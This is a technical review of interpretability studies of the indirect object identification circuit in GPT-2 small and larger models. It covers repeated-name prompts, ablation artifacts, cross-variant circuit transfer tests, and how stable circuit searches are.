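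Their alternative scores each connection separately at each position and adds connections between positions, through which a head at one token reads from another. This raises the number of possible connections for an IOI prompt from about 32,000 to nearly 600,000. Since sentences differ in length, the method first divides them into labeled spans, such as "IO", "S1" or "the action", and combines scores within each span. The resulting circuits matched the model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignore position.

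The spans have to appear in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat ABBA and BABA as separate datasets. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A head at S1 can read from IO in an ABBA sentence, but in a BABA sentence only a head at IO can read from S1, so some connections in one order have no counterpart in the other. The word after S1, which the induction heads attend to, also changes from "went" in ABBA to "and" in BABA. Putting both names in a single span would allow a combined search, but it would mix the signals from the right and wrong answers.

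This separation avoids the errors of averaging, but it can't show whether the two orders share a mechanism, because the method produces two circuits either way. Franco and colleagues avoid that problem by tracing each prompt with its positions intact, then ignoring the positions when they compare circuits. Accuracy also differs between the two orders. In tests by Haklay and colleagues, GPT-2 small gave the right name for 92.5% of ABBA prompts and 87.1% of BABA prompts, whereas Llama-3-8B did slightly better on BABA, with 73.4% against 71.7%.

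## Prompts in which both names are repeated

The three-step algorithm of Wang and colleagues still works when the two names are swapped, but it fails when the recipient's name is repeated. Suppose the standard example, "When Mary and John went to the store", is changed by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. Step 1 then lists Mary, John, Mary and John. Step 2 removes every name that occurs more than once, which now means both, so step 3 has no name to output. A model that worked exactly this way would favor neither name, so its logit difference would be about zero and it would be right about half the time.

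People have no trouble with the sentence because John is the one giving the drink. Wang and colleagues also state the task as a simpler rule, to predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. In the standard prompts, John is both the only repeated name and the subject of the last clause, so the two rules always agree. When both names repeat, the repetition rule implies a logit difference near zero, while the subject rule implies the usual 3.5.

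The circuit suggests an intermediate outcome, in which Mary's lead over John would shrink without disappearing. S-inhibition heads only reduce the attention a name receives, and they could do this to both names at once, to different degrees.

### The first tests on the full model

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used prompts that repeat both names to test whether knowledge of the circuit could help someone make the model fail. They took their usual templates and, between the trip to the store and the gift, added a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day" or "Mary was tired". As a control, they added the same kind of sentence about the giver.

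| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the giver | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the recipient | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence is not in itself the problem. A third mention of John made the model slightly better, while a second mention of Mary cut the odds in favor of the right name from about 35 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. The 23.4% error rate is also far above normal. *gpt 2 sometimes fails at ioi*, a forum post, tested all of the roughly 9 million BABA prompts that the original templates and word lists allow and found that GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in 1.348% of them.

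Neither rule fits these results. The model chose correctly in more than three quarters of the prompts, which is more often than the repetition rule predicts, but it made far more errors than the subject rule predicts.

Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model handles them. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the recipient (IO2) as well as the second mention of the giver (S2). They could not explain this from their analysis, because the recipient's name isn't repeated in the standard prompts or in the three-name prompts they used for ablation. They also tested only the full model, not the 26 heads on their own.

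### DoubleIO and TripleIO

In 2024, Nainani and colleagues ran that test on two new sets of 200 prompts each. The DoubleIO prompts mention the recipient twice, as in the "Mary was happy" example, and the TripleIO prompts mention the recipient three times. Both mention the giver twice. They ran the full model on these prompts, and also ran the original circuit with everything outside it mean-ablated. They calculated the circuit's faithfulness by dividing its logit difference by the full model's.

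| Prompts | Mentions of IO and S | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1 and 2 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 3.119/3.484 = 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2 and 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 2.722/2.118 = 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3 and 2 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 3.174/1.227 = 2.586 |

Nainani and colleagues write that GPT-2 small answers the DoubleIO example correctly with about 89% confidence. This seems to be the probability of "Mary" when "Mary" and "John" are the only options, since a logit difference of 2.118 then converts to 89%. The same conversion gives 97% for the standard prompts and 77% for TripleIO, but it is only approximate for an average over many prompts. These percentages aren't comparable with the probabilities that Wang and colleagues report, which cover the whole vocabulary.

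Adding one sentence that mentions the recipient again lowered the logit difference by 2.32 in the 2022 experiment but by only 1.37 on DoubleIO. The size of the drop apparently depends a good deal on the wording of the prompts.

The faithfulness of 2.586 in the right-hand column means that the circuit behaves very differently from the model it is supposed to describe, not that it explains the model unusually well. The deterioration is clearer in the plain gap between model and circuit, which grows from 0.37 on the standard prompts to 0.60 on DoubleIO and 1.95 on TripleIO.

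Faithfulness rises almost entirely because the model's logit difference, the denominator of the ratio, shrinks. If the circuit's logit difference had been exactly 3.119 on all three sets, faithfulness would still have been 1.47 on DoubleIO and 2.54 on TripleIO. The extra mentions of Mary barely affect the circuit, whose actual logit difference stayed between 2.7 and 3.2 with no downward trend, while the model's fell by almost two thirds.

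The circuit also scored above 1 on the original prompts in some tests by Miller and colleagues. But Nainani and colleagues changed the prompts and kept the circuit the same, so any explanation of the increase from 0.895 to 2.586 must involve the additional names.

### S2 hacking, head by head

They explain this by an effect they call S2 hacking, which depends on the original circuit being defined as a list of heads at particular positions in the sentence. The 26 heads at their assigned positions make up only 1.1% of the combinations of head and position in the model. Duplicate token head 3.0, for example, belongs to the circuit only at S2. The original test lets 3.0 run normally at S2 and replaces its output with an average at every other position.

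This makes little difference on the standard prompts, because no other name repeats. But in a DoubleIO prompt, one of the ablated positions is the second "Mary", and the average that replaces the output there contains no information that "Mary" has occurred before.

| Head | Position | In the full model | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (duplicate token) | IO2, the second "Mary" | Detects the earlier "Mary" | Ablated |
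| 3.0 (duplicate token) | S2, the second "John" | Detects the earlier "John" | Runs normally |
| 5.5 and 5.9 (induction) | IO2 | Attend to "and", the word after the first "Mary" | Ablated |
| 5.5 and 5.9 (induction) | S2 | Attend to "went", the word after the first "John" | Run normally |
| 8.6 (S-inhibition) | END | Finds two names marked as repeated | Finds only "John" marked as repeated |

Head 8.6 collects the result at the end of the sentence. In the full model, it can read from both S2 and IO2. The signal it copies from S2 steers the name mover heads away from John, and the signal from IO2 presumably steers them away from Mary, so the two oppose each other. In the circuit, only the signal about John remains. Head 8.6 attends mainly to S2, the name mover heads avoid John, and the circuit favors "Mary" by about as much as in a standard prompt.

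These heads probably interact in more complicated ways than the table shows. Where an S-inhibition head attends depends on its keys, which earlier heads influence. Wang and colleagues found that heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 helped the right answer through their effect on these keys, while duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 had the opposite effect. A stronger signal that a name is repeated therefore doesn't always make head 8.6 attend to it more.

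The researchers' ablation makes the problem easier, although the term "hacking" suggests a trick that the model uses. GPT-2 small runs head 3.0 at every position in every sentence, including at the second "Mary". Nainani and colleagues present S2 hacking as the reason the circuit succeeds on prompts where the algorithm should fail. This is convincing for the isolated circuit, but it can't explain why the full model succeeds, because nothing in the full model protects the name mover heads from the signal about Mary.

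S2 hacking also means that DoubleIO doesn't test the circuit as intended. The prompt contains two repeated names, but the part of the circuit that detects repetition works at only one of them. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive something close to an ordinary IOI problem, on which the three-step algorithm works. The circuit's high scores of 2.722 and 3.174 are thus consistent with the algorithm as a description of the circuit, but the model's own scores of 2.118 and 1.227, both clearly above zero, are evidence against it as a description of GPT-2 small.

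### The enlarged circuits

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts and assembled a circuit for each set. Both circuits have the same 26 heads as the original, but more connections feed into those heads. The original circuit has 110 connections, the DoubleIO circuit has 120 and the TripleIO circuit has 130. The new circuits had a faithfulness of 0.765 on DoubleIO and 0.778 on TripleIO.

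Multiplying these ratios by the model's scores gives logit differences of about 1.62 and 0.95, compared with 2.722 and 3.174 for the original circuit on the same prompts. Adding 10 connections therefore lowered the score by about 1.1, and adding 20 lowered it by about 2.2. The enlarged circuits are worse at the task, which makes them resemble the model more closely. This is good evidence that S2 hacking is real. If the original circuit did too well because it could not detect the repetition of Mary, restoring that input should lower its score.

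The enlarged circuits now fall short of the model by about 0.50 on DoubleIO and 0.27 on TripleIO, so something outside them seems to help the model predict Mary. It could be whatever allows GPT-2 small to treat the two repeated names differently, in which case the circuits lack the most interesting part of the mechanism. It could also be whatever the original circuit misses on the standard prompts, where it reaches only 0.895.

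The difference between 0.895 and 0.77 is too small to decide between these possibilities. Miller and colleagues found that the original circuit's faithfulness rises with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and is consistently higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts. A change in the number of prompts or in the mix of the two types could therefore shift the score without any change in the circuit.

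Nainani and colleagues also report that head 2.2, one of the two previous token heads, favors the first name in the sentence. The original account of these heads includes no such preference. It isn't clear whether the preference helps the model. If head 2.2 gives the induction heads more information about the first name, it may strengthen the signal against Mary in "When Mary and John ..." and against John in "When John and Mary ...". Scoring the two name orders separately would show whether this happens.

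### Whether the model reuses the whole circuit

Nainani and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small reuses all of the original circuit's components and mechanisms and only adds connections. The original connections make up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit and 85% of the TripleIO circuit.

How much this result shows depends on how the researchers searched for the circuit. If they started with an existing circuit and looked only for connections to add, the result would always contain the whole original circuit, even if the model had stopped using part of it. The 92% would then measure how many connections they added, and the procedure would guarantee the finding that every old connection is still there. To avoid this, a search has to start without an existing circuit, as Rai and colleagues did in 2026 with several IOI variants, including "filler" prompts that resemble DoubleIO.

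The new path patching adds some independent evidence because it measures effects on the new prompts. GPT-2 small could have used different heads to copy the name when both names were repeated. If patching the three name mover heads again causes the largest drop in the logit difference, the model has reused them, and that result doesn't depend on where the search started. The same holds for any other head with a large effect.

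The evidence is weaker for the rest of the circuit. The eight backup name mover heads contribute mainly after researchers disable the ordinary name mover heads. Wang and colleagues describe their cutoff for this group as arbitrary and say the exact choice hardly affects the circuit. To establish that the model reuses these eight in particular, researchers would have to disable the name mover heads on DoubleIO prompts and check whether the same eight compensate.

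The results of path patching also depend on the companion prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of patching them, using the same original prompts with different companions. With the usual three-name companions, induction head 5.5 ranks second. With companions that replace key words with similar ones, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. The three-name companions remove the repetition, so patching with them reveals the heads that respond to it, while other companions may not reveal those heads.

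DoubleIO prompts complicate this choice because they repeat both names. A companion prompt with unrelated names throughout removes both repetitions, so patching measures the combined effect of a signal that helps the right answer and one that hurts it. A head that carries both signals could appear unimportant because they partly cancel. Changing only the second "John" would isolate the helpful signal, and changing only the second "Mary" the harmful one. These three comparisons need not produce exactly the same list of connections.

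The most direct test of reuse would be to remove each old connection from the enlarged circuit and measure the effect on DoubleIO prompts. The overlap and faithfulness of the enlarged circuits were not measured this way, and both could be just as high if some of the 110 connections did nothing. In the original study, Wang and colleagues tested whether each head was necessary, but not whether each connection was.

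Most of the 110 connections may in fact have entered the circuit as groups. Connecting every head in a class to every head in the class it feeds gives the following count:

- 2 previous token heads to 4 induction heads: 8 connections
- 7 duplicate token and induction heads to 4 S-inhibition heads: 28 connections
- 4 S-inhibition heads to 13 name mover heads of all kinds: 52 connections
- 13 name mover heads to the output: 13 connections

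That is 101 connections, excluding any from the input. In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues patched from one head at a time into a group of receiving heads, such as the queries of all three name mover heads. A large effect shows that the sending head matters to the group, but not that it matters to every member.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) also found direct evidence that the original circuit contains unnecessary connections. They added a random path to the circuit, assuming it would contribute nothing, and then removed one of the path's connections to see how much the output changed. They did this with 10,000 random connections to set a standard for judging whether a connection is unnecessary. Some of the IOI circuit's connections were unnecessary by this standard, and when they removed the least important ones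 step by step, about 20% could go while faithfulness stayed the same.

Shi and colleagues took their version of the circuit from an earlier study of automatic search, so the percentage may not apply to the 110 connections that Nainani and colleagues count. If it did, about 22 of them would be unnecessary even on the standard prompts, more than either new circuit adds. A connection the model doesn't need for the original task can still appear in the DoubleIO circuit, and would then count as reused in the overlap.

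Shi and colleagues report that the faithfulness score did not change steadily as they removed more connections. They attribute this to components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name mover heads. Removing a helpful connection and a harmful one together may leave the score unchanged, so a subset's faithfulness doesn't show that the removed connections had no effect. A removal test on DoubleIO would therefore have to consider connections in combination as well as one at a time, much as Wang and colleagues did for heads.

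The evidence for reuse is strong for the main heads and their general roles but weak for individual connections, and it does not cover the signals that the heads exchange. For example, head 8.6 may read from S2 in both kinds of prompt but send the name mover heads a different signal when Mary's name is also repeated.

### "Mary Park" and "Cedar Park"

An experiment posted to an online forum in August 2026 used prompts that repeat the recipient's name in a less conspicuous place. One prompt reads "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". Its control replaces "Mary Park" with "Cedar Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differed in a single word.

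The second "Mary" lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.23 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.08 to 0.38, p = 0.0024). The effect varied widely across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.84, and in many pairs the extra mention probably left the logit difference unchanged or raised it. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, or about one prompt in 128.

This drop is about a tenth of what Wang and colleagues measured and about a sixth of what Nainani and colleagues found on DoubleIO. The model clearly detects the repetition, so detecting that a name has occurred before is evidently not enough to suppress it. At the second "Mary", the duplicate token heads placed between 0.53 and 0.57 of their attention on the first "Mary", compared with at most 0.001 at "Cedar". The forum author notes that this is about as strong as their response to a repeated giver.

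The attention patterns suggest that the selection happens at the S-inhibition heads, which mostly still attended to the second "John". One did not change, and two shifted noticeably toward the second "Mary" but still attended more to "John" on average. The name mover heads still attended mainly to the recipient. The negative name mover heads shifted toward the second "Mary" much more than the ordinary name mover heads did, and the forum author has no explanation for this.

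The forum author only observed attention and did not patch or ablate anything, so the experiment can't show that the S-inhibition heads' preference for "John" protects the right answer. A head may attend to a word without copying anything important from it, and other heads may compensate. The author plans ablations to find out what changes the S-inhibition heads' behavior.

Differences in grammar may explain why "Mary Park" has so little effect. In the DoubleIO example and in the prompts from 2022, the second "Mary" is the subject of a clause, just as "John" is the subject of the last one. In "went to Mary Park", "Mary" is part of a place name. GPT-2 small has not yet processed "Park" when it reaches "Mary", but it has processed "went to", which already makes "Mary" an unlikely subject. The S-inhibition heads could attend to repeated names that are also subjects. If so, they would divide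 their attention only when a prompt contains two such names.

But the experiments also differ in other ways. The forum prompts use different templates, on which the model makes more errors to begin with, and they insert one word where the other studies insert a sentence. To isolate the effect of grammar, an experiment would have to use both kinds of repetition with the same names and final clause.

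Position is another possible explanation. In all of these prompts, "John" is both the subject of the last clause and the last name before the end, so a head that favored the most recent repeated name would also favor "John". The two explanations make different predictions for a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John, who was glad that Mary had come, gave a drink to", where Mary is the most recent name but John is still the giver. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads, and there was little need to on the standard prompts, where only one name repeats.

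## Passive voice, a third name and letters instead of names

Rai and colleagues wrote seven kinds of IOI prompt, searched for a circuit on each, and then ran each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. They did this in GPT-2 small and in two much larger models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every search started from the whole model, so the procedure didn't force the circuits to resemble one another.

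### The seven kinds of prompt

Each prompt begins with some people going to the store. The table shows who they are, how the prompt continues, and how often each model answered correctly in 500 prompts.

| Variant | People in the opening | Rest of the prompt | Answer | GPT-2 small | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | Mary and John, in either order | John gave a drink to | Mary | – | – | – |
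| ABBA | Mary and John | John gave a drink to | Mary | 98.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| BABA | John and Mary | John gave a drink to | Mary | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Passive | Mary and John | John was given a drink by | Mary | 94.8% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Three names | Mary, John and Sam | John and Mary gave a drink to | Sam | 60.8% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Filler | Mary and John | Mary was talking on the phone. John gave a drink to | Mary | 68.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
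| Letters | Person X and Person Y | Person X gave a drink to Person | Y | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The two-name variant pools ABBA and BABA prompts, so it has no accuracy figure of its own.

Unlike the other prompts, the passive prompt requires the model to name the giver. John is the giver in "John gave a drink to" but the recipient in "John was given a drink by", so the right answer is no longer an indirect object. The two people swap roles, although Rai and colleagues describe the roles of giver and recipient as preserved. The rule "pick the unrepeated name" still works, and so does "pick the name that isn't the subject of the last clause", because John is the grammatical subject either way. A circuit that works on both sentences must therefore rely on something like repetition or grammar, and not on who receives the drink.

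The filler prompt breaks the repetition rule because both names now occur twice. The three-name prompt follows the rule but gives the model two names to exclude. The letter prompt also follows the rule, but it ends in "Person", which has already been followed twice by X and once by Y. A head that continues repeated patterns would therefore favor X, the wrong answer.

GPT-2 small does poorly on two of the variants. Its accuracy on filler prompts is 68.4%, somewhat below the 76.6% that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 with similar extra sentences. Rai and colleagues warn that when a model is much less accurate on one variant, a circuit may do badly there because the variant is difficult, even if the mechanism is the same. This hardly affects the two larger models, which scored at least 97.8% on every type of prompt.

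### How they decided that a transfer had failed

The procedure for a pair of variants, here called i and j, has five steps.

1. Run EAP-IG on 600 prompts of each variant and keep the top 5% of connections as its circuit. That is about 1,625 connections in GPT-2 small and roughly 50,000 in the larger models.
2. Score each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts of its own variant, with the empty circuit at 0 and the full model at 1.
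3. Run the circuit from i on the 200 test prompts of j. Its shortfall is the score of j's own circuit on those prompts minus the score of the circuit from i.
4. Estimate how much a score varies by chance. For each variant, draw two random samples of 200 from the test prompts, allowing repeats, and score the variant's own circuit on both. Do this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference that 95% of these pairs of scores stay below.
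5. Count the transfer from i to j as failed if the shortfall is larger than both variants' noise floors.

The noise floors for IOI ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. They account only for random variation in which test prompts were sampled. A new search on different prompts of the same variant would also return a somewhat different circuit, and the floors don't include this variation.

The companion sentence limits what this procedure can detect. Rai and colleagues, like Hanna and colleagues before them, changed only the second "John" to a random name (or both givers in the three-name prompts). Information in these models flows only forward, so everything before that word is identical in the original and the companion. EAP-IG multiplies by the difference between the two, so its scores are zero there, and ablating a connection at an early position replaces a value with itself. The search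 and the test therefore cover only the processing from the second "John" onward. Ge and colleagues found that GPT-2 small marks "Mary" differently in the two name orders as soon as it reads her name, and this procedure would miss a difference of that kind.

### The 21 pairs

Rai and colleagues compared variants only within three groups. The first contains two names, three names and filler; the second, ABBA, BABA and passive; and the third, two names and letters. This gives seven pairs per model and 21 in total. Circuits transferred in both directions for three pairs, in one direction for 14 and in neither for four. In the table below, "BABA → ABBA" means that the BABA circuit worked on ABBA prompts but the ABBA circuit failed on BABA prompts.

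| Pair | GPT-2 small | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA and BABA | BABA → ABBA | both | BABA → ABBA |
| ABBA and passive | ABBA → passive | passive → ABBA | both |
| BABA and passive | BABA → passive | passive → BABA | BABA → passive |
| Two and three names | three → two | three → two | three → two |
| Two names and filler | two → filler | both | filler → two |
| Three names and filler | three → filler | three → filler | neither |
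| Two names and letters | neither | neither | neither |

IOI circuits transferred in both directions in only 14% of pairs, compared with 35% of the 115 pairs from the other three tasks in the study. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence of words transferred in both directions in all nine pairs, so the criterion does not produce failures on every task.

Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. These are the scores for the four IOI pairs:

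| Model | Circuit from | Tested on | Own circuit's score | Transferred circuit's score | Shortfall (points) | Noise floor (points) | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | two names | letters | 0.83 | 0.56 | 27.0 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 small | letters | two names | 0.73 | 0.60 | 12.7 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| Qwen | two names | letters | 0.84 | 0.76 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 0.39 |
| Qwen | letters | two names | 0.93 | 0.66 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 0.39 |
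| Llama | two names | letters | 0.92 | 0.78 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 0.38 |
| Llama | letters | two names | 0.90 | 0.79 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 0.38 |
| Llama | three names | filler | 0.98 | 0.91 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| Llama | filler | three names | 0.98 | 0.73 | 24.2 | 4.7 | 0.47 |

In GPT-2 small, the letter circuit reproduces 83% of the model's performance on letter prompts, and the name circuit reproduces 56%. This shortfall of 27 points is far above the noise floor of 4, so the name circuit fails to transfer to letter prompts. On name prompts, the name circuit reproduces 73% and the letter circuit 60%, a shortfall of 12.7 points, which is also above the floor. The circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.30. Each contains 1,625 connections, so they share about 750, or 46%.

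For comparison, two searches on separate halves of the same variant had an index of 0.58, so they shared about 73% of their connections. Two random sets of this size would have an index of 0.026. The name and letter circuits therefore overlap much more than random sets would, but less than two searches for the same circuit. Overlap alone would not have been enough to identify which pairs transfer. Across all four tasks, the median index was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

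Even the failed transfers recovered more than half of the model's performance. By contrast, a circuit for an unrelated task, continuing word sequences, scored −0.47 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Names and letters thus seem to share much of their processing, and the disagreement is about the rest.

The result for letters also holds with a different search method. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues repeated most of the comparisons with circuits they found by ablating each connection directly, without the gradient approximation. On letters, the name circuit scored 0.62 and the letter circuit scored 0.90. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.65 and the name circuit scored 0.94. The cause of the poor transfer is less certain, because the repeated word "Person" may require additional connections unrelated to whether the people have names or letters. Prompts such as "When X and Y went to the store, X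 gave a drink to" would avoid that complication.

The failure between three names and filler in Llama is weaker evidence. One of its two shortfalls is only 1.7 points above the noise floor. The prompts also differ in two ways, a third person in one and an extra sentence in the other, so the failure can't be attributed to either alone.

### What a one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for the 14 pairs that transferred in only one direction. One is that the mechanism for one variant may contain the mechanism for the other. For example, excluding two names plausibly requires everything that excluding one does, and more. A circuit for three names would then also work for two, but not the other way around.

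Alternatively, the two mechanisms may only partly overlap. Suppose one variant depends on components P and Q, and another on P and R. If R contributes very little, the first circuit can pass the test on the second variant without it. If Q is essential, the second circuit will fail on the first variant. These results would look the same as containment. Running only the shared connections on both variants would help to distinguish partial overlap from full containment, which would leave the simpler variant almost unaffected.

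Comparing the lists of connections can't show whether one mechanism contains another, because every circuit has exactly 5% of the model's connections. If two lists of the same length differ, neither can contain the other, even if one mechanism does contain the other.

A one-way result can also arise because the search found a better circuit for one variant than for the other. The shortfall is relative to the score of the target variant's own circuit, so a poor circuit is easy to match. GPT-2 small's filler circuit scored 0.56 on filler prompts, while the BABA circuit scored 0.89 on them. In 10 of the 14 one-way pairs, the circuit that transferred scored higher on its own prompts than the other circuit did on its own, as we would expect if circuit quality often determined the direction of transfer.

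In Qwen, the ABBA circuit scored 0.93 on passive prompts and the passive circuit scored 1.06. This 13-point difference counts as a failure, even though 0.93 is almost as close to the full model's score of 1 as 1.06 is. The passive circuit worked on both active variants in Qwen, but in GPT-2 small it failed on them, while the active circuits worked on passive prompts. If one sentence form always required more steps than the other, that would not explain why the direction of transfer reversed between models.

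In Llama, the ABBA and BABA circuits scored 0.85 and 1.02 on passive prompts, compared with 0.88 for the passive circuit. Circuits from sentences completed by the recipient's name therefore work well on sentences completed by the giver's name. This supports the idea that the circuit depends on the pattern of names and largely not on the meaning of the verb. It also makes the name "indirect object identification" a little misleading.

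The comparison of two and three names best supports containment. In all three models, the three-name circuit worked on two-name prompts, but the two-name circuit did not work on three-name prompts. Circuit quality does not explain this, since in GPT-2 small and Qwen the three-name circuit scored lower on its own prompts than the two-name circuit did on its own. Direct ablation in GPT-2 small gave the same pattern. On two-name prompts, the three-name circuit scored 0.95 and the two-name circuit 0.94, while on three-name prompts the three-name circuit scored 1.06 and the two-name circuit 0.77.

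The asymmetry between ABBA and BABA in GPT-2 small also appears with both EAP-IG and direct ablation. With EAP-IG, the BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the native circuit's 0.59, but the ABBA circuit scored 0.52 on BABA prompts, far below the native 0.85. With direct ablation, the BABA circuit scored 0.93 on ABBA prompts, above the native 0.87, but the ABBA circuit scored only 0.54 on BABA prompts, compared with the native 0.94. Testing only the BABA circuit would have suggested that one circuit serves both orders. The ABBA circuit's failure on BABA prompts agrees with Franco and colleagues, who found that the signals differ between the orders.

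### Filler prompts and the claim of full reuse

The filler prompts closely resemble the DoubleIO prompts of Nainani and colleagues, who concluded that GPT-2 small reuses the entire original circuit and adds ten connections. If so, a circuit for filler prompts should contain everything that two-name prompts require, while the two-name circuit should lack some connections that filler prompts use. The scores showed the reverse pattern. On two-name prompts, the EAP-IG circuit for filler prompts scored only 0.55, compared with 0.73 for the two-name circuit. On filler prompts, the two-name circuit scored 0.61, compared with 0.56 for the filler circuit.

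The overlap results also seem inconsistent. The DoubleIO circuit and the original have a Jaccard index of 0.92, whereas the GPT-2 small circuits for two names, three names and filler have pairwise indices of 0.52 to 0.57.

Several differences in method could produce this disagreement, and the approximation in EAP-IG is probably the most important. When Rai and colleagues ablated connections directly, the transfer no longer failed. The filler circuit scored 0.94 on two-name prompts, the same as the native circuit, and the two-name circuit scored 0.95 on filler prompts, where the native circuit scored 0.92. Hanna and colleagues had already found that EAP-IG recovers less of the IOI behavior in GPT-2 small than real patching does.

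The starting point of the search explains much of the difference in overlap. Nainani and colleagues only added paths to the original circuit, so the old connections were bound to remain. An independent search could hardly reach an overlap of 0.92, since two searches on halves of the same variant reached only 0.58, and 0.52 to 0.57 is high by comparison. Nainani and colleagues also reran path patching on the new prompts and found the same name mover and S-inhibition heads. The two studies are therefore compatible on the main heads.

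They also treat positions differently. The ten additional connections in the DoubleIO circuit lead from the second "Mary" to heads that were already in the circuit. The EAP-IG circuits ignore position, so a connection that matters at the second "John" is also active at the second "Mary". The additions that Nainani and colleagues count would therefore not show up in an EAP-IG circuit. Haklay and colleagues addressed this limitation.

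S2 hacking arose on DoubleIO because the averages removed the repetition of "Mary". The companion sentence in the filler experiment keeps that repetition, so the signal that marks "Mary" as repeated survives whether or not the circuit includes the connections that produce it. S2 hacking therefore can't occur, and the filler results don't test those connections. The studies also differ in the values they substitute and the positions they ablate, and Miller and colleagues showed that both choices affect the score.

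Finally, the extra sentences differ, and GPT-2 small answers almost a third of the filler prompts incorrectly. A circuit found on these prompts has to reproduce a weak and unreliable preference for "Mary".

This last problem does not arise in the larger models. In Qwen, the two-name and filler circuits each transferred to the other's prompts. In Llama, the filler circuit scored 0.92 on two-name prompts, slightly above the two-name circuit's 0.90, but the two-name circuit scored 0.83 on filler prompts, well below the filler circuit's 0.98. This pattern would be expected if Llama reused the two-name circuit and added components to handle filler, although Nainani and colleagues claimed this kind of reuse only for GPT-2 small.

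### Grouping prompts without labels

All these comparisons depend on categories the researchers chose in advance. Rai and colleagues mixed the variants and grouped the prompts automatically to see whether the model's processing reflects the same categories.

1. For each prompt, compute the EAP-IG score of every connection.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
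3. Compress the resulting lists to 20 numbers per prompt and sort the prompts into clusters with similar numbers.
4. Search for a circuit in each cluster and test it on new prompts.

The procedure receives the number of variants in the mixture, but not which variant each prompt belongs to. Without this number, it typically split two or three variants into about ten groups. As a control, Rai and colleagues divided the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes.

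The clusters perfectly separated prompts with names from prompts with letters in all three models, and three-name prompts formed their own cluster in each. Two-name and filler prompts separated completely in Llama but only partly in GPT-2 small, where 70 of the 99 two-name prompts and 90 of the 99 filler prompts were in their main clusters. In Qwen, where the circuits for these two prompt types transferred in both directions, the prompts shared a cluster.

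In GPT-2 small, most ABBA and BABA prompts fell into separate clusters, and the passive prompts were spread across all three clusters. In the larger models, Qwen and Llama, ABBA and BABA prompts shared a cluster, and most passive prompts formed another. The signal tracing of Franco and colleagues, a quite different method, also divided prompts by name order in GPT-2 small.

A separate cluster shows that different connections score highly on those prompts, but not that the model uses a different mechanism. Makou and colleagues argue that transfer tests are needed to confirm structural differences, and these tests don't confirm some of the clusters. For example, Llama's prompts for adding two numbers and adding three numbers separated perfectly, yet the two circuits' scores matched to two decimal places on both kinds of sum.

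The circuits from the clusters gave more mixed results than the clusters themselves. Across IOI and a task about which object is in which box, circuits had failed to transfer in either direction between seven pairs of variants. For four of these pairs, different cluster circuits worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random splits produced the same kind of division for two of the seven. For pairs with transfer in one or both directions, cluster circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random splits. The method therefore recovers the sharpest differences, such as the one between names and letters, but can't reliably confirm the subtler ones that make up most of the IOI results.

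## Repeating the search without changing the task

Rai and colleagues searched for the same circuit twice, using a separate half of the prompts each time, and the two results differed considerably. We need to know how much circuits differ when the task stays the same before we can interpret a difference between two circuits.

### Resampling the prompts

A search keeps the connections with the highest average scores. These averages vary from one sample of prompts to the next, so a connection near the cutoff can be kept in one search and dropped in another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this affects the resulting circuit.

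They first ablated each connection in GPT-2 small directly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary between prompts.

They then built 100 datasets by bootstrapping, drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared every pair of circuits. They also repeated the search on newly generated prompts and on paraphrases. The table gives the average Jaccard index for IOI and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's.

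| Model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (69%) | 0.76 (22%) | 0.74 (18%) |

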